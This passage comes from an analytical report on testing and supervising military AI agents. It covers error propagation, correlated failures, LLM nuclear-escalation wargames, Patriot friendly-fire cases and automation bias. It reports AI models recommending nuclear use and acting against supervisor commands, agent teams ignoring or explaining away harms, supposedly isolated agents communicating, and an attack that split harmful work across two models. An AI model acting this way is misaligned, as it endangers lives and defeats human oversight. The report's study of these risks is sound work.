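Whether this works depends on what passes between the two parts. The agent's action is $a = f(x, m)$, where $x$ is the current input, $m$ is the memory and $f$ is the frozen part. Even if $f$ stays constant, $a$ can change when $m$ changes. Dabas and colleagues tested essentially this arrangement, with fixed models and varying memories, and the actions changed. Shao and colleagues found the same with their coding agent. If the memory reaches the frozen part as free text, freezing that part gives little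 protection.

Testers can check the frozen part more thoroughly if the adaptive part can send it only a limited set of messages. For example, if the adaptive part may pass on only one of 20 ship types and one of five levels of confidence, there are 100 possible messages, and testers can try the frozen part with every one of them. Whatever the adaptive part learns later, it can only select from those messages. The drawback is that it can no longer pass on other useful information, such as that the local fleet stays in port on Fridays.

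Even then, the frozen part will respond to a wrong label exactly as it did in testing, so the design limits the consequences of a mistake without making mistakes rarer. This limit is valuable for a system that moves frigates or assigns aircraft. It is less useful for the maritime agent, whose main output is labels on the map, because an officer acts on those labels and the officer's response cannot be fixed in advance.

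A different division looks more promising for the map. The navy could let the store of observations grow, freeze the procedure that turns observations into labels, and delete all inferences at the end of each watch. The agent would then rebuild its labels from radar tracks, sonar recordings and aircraft images, and the relieving officer could ask which of these support a given label. Rebuilding takes computing time and loses some context. It also requires a record of where each item in memory came from, and Richard and colleagues report that working systems seldom keep one. A false observation would still do harm for as long as it stayed in the store.

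The frozen procedure would not adapt by itself. If the enemy started draping fishing nets over its minelayers, engineers would have to notice, change the procedure and release a new version. This would be slower than letting the agent adapt on its own, but the change would have a date and a version number, and somebody would know to run the tests again.

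## The spread of machine decisions

While engineers prepare a corrected version of a system, the old version keeps producing labels and other systems keep acting on them. The harm a fault does in the meantime depends on speed, propagation and escalation, which the phrase "machine speed" tends to lump together. Speed is the number of decisions a system makes per minute. Propagation is the spread of an error or decision from one machine or unit to others that act on it. Escalation here means that two opponents' systems react to each other and each move provokes a stronger reply.

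Each of these can occur without the others. A ship's close-in gun decides very quickly, but one bad engagement doesn't cause the next. An error on a sea chart, such as a misplaced rock, can spread through later editions for decades. In July 1914 the European powers escalated by telegram and railway timetable, often with days between moves. A remedy for one may therefore do little about another. For example, limiting an agent to ten recommendations an hour won't stop forty units from receiving the same wrong recommendation.

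### Speed and delay

Suppose a system makes $\lambda$ decisions an hour, a fault spoils a fraction $q$ of them, and $D$ hours pass before somebody finds and stops the fault. The number of bad decisions made by then is

$$N = \lambda q D$$

If a fault spoils every decision, the number of bad decisions made before anyone notices is the decision rate times the detection delay. US forces struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day of the Iran campaign. If an outdated map layer had corrupted one target in twenty and nobody had noticed for six hours, 12 or 13 strikes would have relied on it. At the campaign's average of about 14 targets an hour, the same fault and delay would have affected about four strikes.

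Software raises $\lambda$ much more easily than it lowers $D$. To find out what a bomb hit, a staff may have to wait until a satellite passes over or the smoke clears. A staff that doubles its pace and still waits for the morning's images makes twice as many mistakes before it learns of them, even if the software is as accurate as the people it replaced. An accuracy test measures only $q$, so it can't detect this increase.

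### How one error becomes many

Let $r$ be the average number of further errors that each error triggers at the next step. One original error then leads to an average of $r^k$ new errors at step $k$. If $r$ is 1.5, the sixth step adds about 11 errors ($1.5^6 \approx 11.4$), bringing the average total, including the original, to about 32. If $r$ is 0.8, the sixth step adds about a quarter of an error, and the average total never exceeds $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to tell whether an outbreak will grow.

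In a headquarters, $r$ is roughly the number of recipients times the chance that each one acts on the error and passes it on. If a wrong label goes to five systems and each has a 30 percent chance of doing this, $r$ is 1.5. A check that caught half the errors at every step would reduce $r$ to 0.75, so even fairly poor checks can stop an error from spreading. But connecting the agent to ten systems instead of five would double $r$ from 1.5 to 3, even if the agent's accuracy stayed the same. Richard and colleagues cite research that also implies that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

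The model is too simple in at least two respects. Growth stops once every unit has the error, and $r$ can rise before then because an error may gain credibility each time an agent relays it. Suppose the maritime agent gives even odds that a contact is a trawler, and an aircraft's image favours "trawler" by four to one. The agent puts the probability of a trawler at 80 percent and shares the label with an ally, whose own agent adds it to the allied picture. The first agent reads that picture, mistakes the label for a second, independent report of equal strength, and raises its estimate to 94 percent (odds of 16 to 1), although nobody has looked at the contact again. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting and guard against it by asking where a report came from, which an agent can do only if somebody recorded the origin.

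Small variations can also grow along a chain without any single decision being clearly wrong. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four language-model agents run the retailer, distributor, factory and supplier in a simulated supply chain. Customers bought about 12 units per period. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a score of 1 means that the orders varied as much as demand. The retailer scored between 7 and 25, and the supplier between 13 and 179. The agents tended to order nothing for a while and then order in bulk, although the game gave them no advantage for placing fewer orders. Military fuel and ammunition requests pass through similar chains, and a burst of orders from one division could look to a depot like preparation for an offensive.

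These swings are not unique to language models. A textbook inventory formula scored about 41 at the supplier in undisturbed games, and people have long produced the same swings in a classroom version. Amar's numbers are very rough, since the pilot used three small models, three demand sequences and only 12 periods per game. When Amar reran one game with the same model, settings and demand, the supplier's score went from 8 to 134. A tester who ran such a chain only once could easily approve a system that was calm in that run but would have been chaotic in another. An early round also recorded failed calls to the model as decisions to order nothing. If those failures had not been counted separately, this fault in the test equipment would have been mistaken for the model's behaviour.

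### Failures that come together

Armies often protect themselves against a faulty system by adding others. If three systems each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million ($0.01^3$). If all three run the same model on the same data, they may fail in the same cases, and so fail together up to 1 percent of the time, which is 10,000 times as often.

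Most real arrangements fall in between. Let $p$ be each system's failure rate and $\beta$ the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all three. Then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^3$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and $\beta$ at 10 percent, all three fail together in about one case in 1,000. The systems could disagree on nine failures in ten and still fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Testers who examine them one at a time would find three failure rates of 1 percent and learn nothing about $\beta$. To estimate it, they have to give all three systems the same cases and count the shared failures.

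Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers, because fleets built on one or two underlying models can all fail for the same reason. The Pentagon has cleared eight vendors, which makes this possible, but models from different vendors are not necessarily independent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese developers about nuclear policy. DeepSeek and GLM gave more similar advice than any other pair on how far to escalate a crisis, but they differed considerably on arms control. When asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time. Similar advice doesn't show that models make the same errors, but the results suggest that a ministry can't choose two models once and assume that they will differ on every task.

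Running copies separately does not guarantee independence either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Why tests of parts do not add up

Engineers normally test components first and then test the assembly mainly for interactions, without repeating every component test. This is reasonable when a written specification fixes what passes between the components. For example, if a radar sends a bearing in degrees and the fire-control computer expects one, a tester can check both sides of the connection. Agents, however, exchange text that one writes and another interprets while the system is running. An agent that passed its tests may therefore receive inputs quite different from those the testers used.

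In the planning system from Richard and colleagues, subagents for sustainment (fuel, ammunition and repairs), strikes and intelligence collection each return a valid plan, but the plans can conflict. Suppose the sustainment agent schedules a fuel convoy to cross a bridge at 06:00 on Tuesday, assuming the brigade will have crossed by then. The strike agent assumes the brigade is still on the near bank and recommends destroying the bridge at 05:00 to stop a counterattack. The collection agent has Wednesday as the start of the operation and keeps its drones elsewhere. An expert in each field could approve that field's plan, but together the plans would leave the brigade without fuel and the road unwatched.

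Testing each subagent alone could not have found this fault, because it arises only in the combined plan. Suppose each subagent always produces a sound plan for the timetable it assumes, and each independently assumes the most natural timetable 90 percent of the time. All three would share that timetable in $0.9^3$, or about 73 percent, of cases. About a quarter of the combined plans would then contain a clash, or nearly half with six subagents, even though every subagent had passed all its own tests.

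Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got harmful output less than 3 percent of the time using either of two models alone, but 43 percent of the time by splitting the work between them. The experiment involved an attacker, whereas the subagents in the planning case all cooperate, but in both cases the result depends on how someone combines the parts.

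The obvious answer is to test the whole assembly, but this takes more runs than one might expect. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The software that connects the agents can also matter about as much as the model. A team that replaces one subagent or rewires the existing ones therefore has to test the whole assembly again, even if the new subagent has been certified.

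### Who is responsible for the whole?

Agents that have all the relevant information can still fail as a team because none of them acts on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have had to treat 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharge the other 73 patients at $500 each, for an average of $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

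The teams had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests of a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform, as are the team's own results on a different task.

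Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did. When teams discovered that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence is weaker for news articles, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

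Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole program. A group chat helped two models somewhat with sepsis. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Armies have long had something similar, a chief of staff who answers for the whole plan and can send back any part of it. The planning agents would need an equivalent, which could be a person. If it is another agent, it needs wide authority over the rest, and its mistakes will affect them all. The experiments covered only Claude models in civilian tasks with no enemy. They measured which goal the agents favoured when goals conflicted, so a low safety score reflects a bad choice more than a mistake in carrying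 out the task. But commanders routinely face conflicts like these, for instance between striking quickly and confirming who is inside a building.

### Crises between language models

If two opponents escalate by answering each move with one 10 percent stronger, the moves double in strength after about seven replies. That takes a week at one reply a day, which leaves time for diplomats to meet, but just over an hour at one reply every ten minutes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's patrol works the same way, two misreadings could start a battle that neither government ordered.

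There is no public record of two armies using language models against each other in war, so the evidence comes from simulations. The largest recent one is the August 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how the question described the threat, and asked every model each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

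In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The combined rate averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the combined rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT and GLM, but did not significantly raise it for the other models.

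The variation between runs may matter more to a commander than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore give their general very different advice. Consistency alone would not make the advice safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

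Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so no opponent replied. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of one game against itself.

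| Level reached or exceeded | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, and after only 18 percent of those at or above the level of tactical use. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any.

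GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint misjudged it at the end. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. Even so, a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have described the model as cautious.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. These accidents combine a propagated error with an escalating opponent, because the other side responds to the mistake as if it were deliberate.

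The percentages in the table are much less precise than they look. By the reasoning used earlier for a clean test record, Claude's zero in 14 is compatible with a true rate of all-out war of up to about 19 percent, even if the games were independent. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that about five repetitions make the results of question-and-answer tests considerably more stable, but argues that play against a reacting opponent needs more. It is also difficult to isolate causes in such games. *The Prompt War* (2025) avoids this problem by varying seven facts in an otherwise fixed scenario, which gives 128 versions. Single questions and two-sided games are best read together, since the questions can show what changes a model's advice and the games can show what happens when an opponent responds.

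Even the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the last move of a game in which only their side has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An alliance that works in several languages could get different advice from the same model without knowing why.

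Some evidence suggests that simple instructions also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a wargame among eight invented nations with one small model, Mistral-7B. Their escalation score averaged 6.37 with the original settings. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's output lowered it to 3.33, and telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered it to 2.76. These are large effects for such small changes, though each average rests on only ten runs. The same adjusted model also played all eight nations. A defence ministry can't rewrite its enemy's prompts, so the experiment probably overstates what one side could achieve alone. Less random output also makes copies of a model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

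The wargame came from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which started much of this research. Five models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, and all five escalated at first. Those models are now obsolete, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. In a later study of twelve newer models, summarised in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, some still launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

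### The stock market crash of 2010

The best-documented case of fast machines reacting to each other comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to an automated program that a large fund used to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program sold contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

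High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In the propagation model, if each contract changes hands $m$ times within a minute, selling one contract leads the program to sell another $0.09m$ in the next. Sales therefore grow from one minute to the next when $m$ exceeds about 11. Every program followed its rules, and testing any one of them alone would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

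The comparison is useful for speed and propagation but misleading about recovery. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, which it could do because all the trades passed through it and it had authority over every trader. Two opposing armies have no shared authority that can pause them both, and a side that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Finally, investors had reason to buy shares that had become too cheap, which pushed prices back up, whereas an army that sees its enemy in disorder has reason to attack.

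In other respects, war is slower than trading, which gives people time to notice many bad orders before anyone carries them out. A computer can sell a contract in a millisecond, but a frigate takes hours to reach a new position and a brigade needs fuel before it can move. The delay protects least where forces are already in place, such as loaded missile launchers, and in cyberattacks, which need no movement. Investigators after a war would also have a much harder job than the regulators, who took almost five months to publish their explanation even with access to the trading records.

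### Can faster machines catch their own errors?

Software that makes decisions quickly can presumably check them quickly too. In the formula for speed, a tenfold increase in $\lambda$ does no extra harm if $D$ falls to a tenth of its previous value. Faster checks can offset faster decisions in this way for many errors. On the first day of the Iran campaign, for example, an automatic check that found a corrupted map layer within a minute would have stopped the fault after it had affected, on average, less than one target.

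But a quick check helps only with the errors it can recognise. If it catches a share $c$ of the errors immediately and the rest wait for the old process, the number of bad decisions becomes $\lambda q(1-c)D$. A staff that works ten times as fast then needs a check that catches 90 percent of the errors to keep that number where it was. An outdated map entry for a school may agree with everything else in the database, and checking it more often won't help until new information arrives from outside. Adding agents doesn't necessarily add scrutiny either, since the reviewers that Srinivasan and colleagues tested were unreliable.

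A different objection is that tests of models acting as presidents show little about models advising real commanders. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. Their test gave the models a fixed list of options, with no way to consult allies or ask for more information, and they have no human answers for comparison. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. In Payne's game, the instructions gave one side a leader who liked taking risks, and some scenarios set bad consequences for backing down. Human players with the same instructions might also have refused to make concessions.

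The simulations therefore can't supply a probability of war, and quoting the 86 percent figure for tactical nuclear use as one is a misuse. They are better evidence of whether a model used as an adviser gives the same answer to the same question, and whether adding a deadline or changing the country alters that answer. An officer who receives only one recommendation can't see this variation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers limited evidence on how far officers would correct for this. It compares 236 West Point cadets with members of the public in a task where participants could revise a target identification after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The findings suggest that military education and experience with AI make a difference. But cadets answering a survey are under far less pressure than a staff in a crisis. GPT-5.2 changed most in the games with deadlines, and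 a real commander facing a deadline would have the least time to question its advice.

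## Human supervision as a safeguard

When armed forces promise human supervision, they often mean that an officer has full authority to reject a machine's recommendation, or just that somebody is at the controls. In either case, the person may be unable to judge the recommendation, for example because they have no time to question it.

In the maritime scenario, a sailor who watches the agent's map but may not alter it is present but has no authority. The midnight officer has the authority to relabel any contact, but would need to know that the "probable trawler" label came from one blurred image and that nobody queried the submarine in order to judge it. The agent doesn't pass this on, so the officer has no more reason to doubt that label than any other on the map.

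In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with American air defence systems. These systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody ever clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, developers and users consider it met even if it means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### What a supervisor needs

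Richard and colleagues summarise the conditions for effective supervision identified in human factors research. Supervisors need an accurate idea of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it performs badly. They also need to follow events outside the system, have the authority and time to intervene before harm occurs, and have a manageable number of things to watch. In studies of people who supervised several vehicles or worked remotely, the time available was consistently one of the best predictors of whether they took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience.

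More automation can weaken these conditions. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, it improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but people became less aware of the situation and recovered less well when the automation failed. Richard and colleagues left methods for verifying supervision out of their assessment, partly because officers can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance is stable enough to measure. If the error rate changes with every update, officers' past experience with the system is a poor guide to its current reliability.

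An officer who needs 30 seconds to check a recommendation can check 120 an hour. If the system produces 600 an hour, the officer can either spend six seconds on each or check 120 properly and let the other 480 through unchecked. Checking all of them properly would take at least five officers.

Even 120 an hour is optimistic, because recommendations don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ an hour, and the officer can check $\mu$ an hour, the average wait before a check begins is

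$$W = \frac{\rho}{2\mu(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

With $\mu$ at 120, the wait is 15 seconds at 60 recommendations an hour, 75 seconds at 100, and nearly five minutes at 114. At 114, the officer is busy 95 percent of the time, and if a mobile launcher will drive off in ten minutes, about half of that time would pass before the officer looked at the recommendation.

Thirty seconds may be enough to check a label on a map, but it is hardly enough to check a building that might be a school. US forces struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day of the Iran campaign. If a proper review takes half an hour, keeping up with that rate would require 21 officers at all times, or 63 over three shifts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend a careful review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. With four half-hour stages, that would take about 250 officers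 over three shifts. About 20 people ran targeting with Maven in the Army's exercises. Adding the reviewers would make that staff more than thirteen times as large, though still far smaller than the 2003 cell of more than 2,000 people.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports a May 2025 experiment that tested West Point cadets for this bias. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested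 or still in testing.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These rates include many trials in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

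Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible as long as the description is true, but an exaggerated test record could mislead officers who have learned to do so.

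The study also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make too much distrust a bigger problem than too much trust. That figure is hard to interpret because the cadets' 516 trials probably include many in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed. The total is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any advice from the algorithm (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524).

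The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 errors in a picture quiz where nobody's life was at stake. The public took the quiz in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alarm, as when an officer never asks about an unflagged contact.

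The comparison group came from a much larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest combined score had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see in this pattern a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

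But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing between two options. For somebody that unsure, following a well-tested adviser may be the best strategy. The curve is still a reason to be careful with short courses, because a brief introduction to AI might make wary officers overconfident. This remains a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed and did not train anyone.

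Better software can also make supervision harder. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers also get little practice at catching rare errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, an officer who checks 120 an hour sees a bad one about once per eight-hour shift. If one in 10,000 is bad, the officer sees one about every ten shifts.

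### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise an engagement before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply, so they fired. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

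The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost all the information available to them favoured shooting. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. But the Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that this crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the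 rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

As a safeguard, commanders then had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, Patriot falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to radar interference. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile.

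Central Command gave a different origin for the track. According to its summary, in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and alerted the coordination centre, which made the same mistake. In both accounts, a second level of command looked at the track and did not catch the error. The officer who gave the order was present and had authority, but misunderstood the system's state. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

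The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 of the roughly 41,000 flights coalition aircraft made. Because real missiles were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American units. A crew deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen needs to know this second rate, and could easily be falsely reassured by the rate per flight.

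Investigators disagree about the deeper cause. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked, but that nobody had put this into the crews' training, which consisted largely of rote drills. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that operators had become less able to follow the wider air situation after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames a lack of contact between soldiers and contractors during software development, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the malfunction. These explanations are compatible, because the contractors could have prevented the wrong symbol from appearing, and better training and communications would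 have given the crew a chance to doubt it.

### Human review of targets in 2026

Much of the public evidence about human review in the Iran campaign is second-hand, and it focuses on the school in Minab. It is well established that missiles hit the school on 28 February and killed many children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts range from 150 to 175. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) notes that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

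So far, only press reports and opinion pieces describe what the reviewers did. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of the unreleased review. Officials involved in the review reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, but Erfan's headline blames only AI. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) similarly describes a combination of old intelligence and errors in AI-assisted targeting.

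David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The inquiry did not report this as a finding, but it is consistent with everything Bloomberg reported, since a person can approve a target without any way of knowing that the building is now a school.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Software may well find outdated entries that a tired analyst would miss, but somebody has to supervise its output too.

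Evidence from other campaigns is not much clearer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. This undermines claims that such tools have already made strikes safer, but it does not show that the AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

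In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on each target it produced. *What is Human in Judgment?* considers those reports probably incorrect, and cites later reporting that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human judgement came before anyone reviewed a target, when commanders decided how certain the system had to be.

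### What an approval rate means

To assess reviewers' work, outsiders would want to know how many recommendations each reviewer saw, how long the reviewer spent on each one and how many the reviewer approved. The approval rate is the easiest of these to measure, but probably also the easiest to misread. Richard and colleagues point out that it rises when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine.

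Suppose a fraction $e$ of recommendations are bad, and officers catch a fraction $c$ of the bad ones and never reject a good one. The approval rate is then $1 - ec$. It depends only on the product of $e$ and $c$, so two very different headquarters can have the same rate:

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 1% | 10% |
| Share of these that officers catch | 90% | 9% |
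| Approval rate | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Bad recommendations approved, per 10,000 | 10 | 910 |

The most direct way to tell A and B apart is to plant recommendations that testers know are bad. Of 20 planted errors, officers at A would catch about 18 and officers at B about two. Testers would need a reliable way to stop any planted recommendation that an officer approved before anyone acted on it. Officers who expect such tests may also be more careful than usual, which distorts the measurement but isn't a bad result.

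An independent team could also re-examine a random sample of approved recommendations. A sample of 100 from B would contain about nine bad recommendations, and the chance of it containing none is below one in 10,000. A sample of 100 from A would most likely contain none. The team would need a way to find out the truth, such as newer images, or it might repeat the officers' mistakes.

Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often officers reject recommendations and recording why. Officers are probably exercising judgement if they reject more recommendations after a faulty update or sensor failure, and probably aren't if the approval rate stays at 99.1 percent. A log of what each officer opened before approving would also help, though an experienced officer may need only a few seconds for an obvious case. Headquarters could also ask officers for their own answer before showing them the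 recommendation, as the aircraft experiments did. This takes longer but shows how often the recommendation changes an officer's answer.

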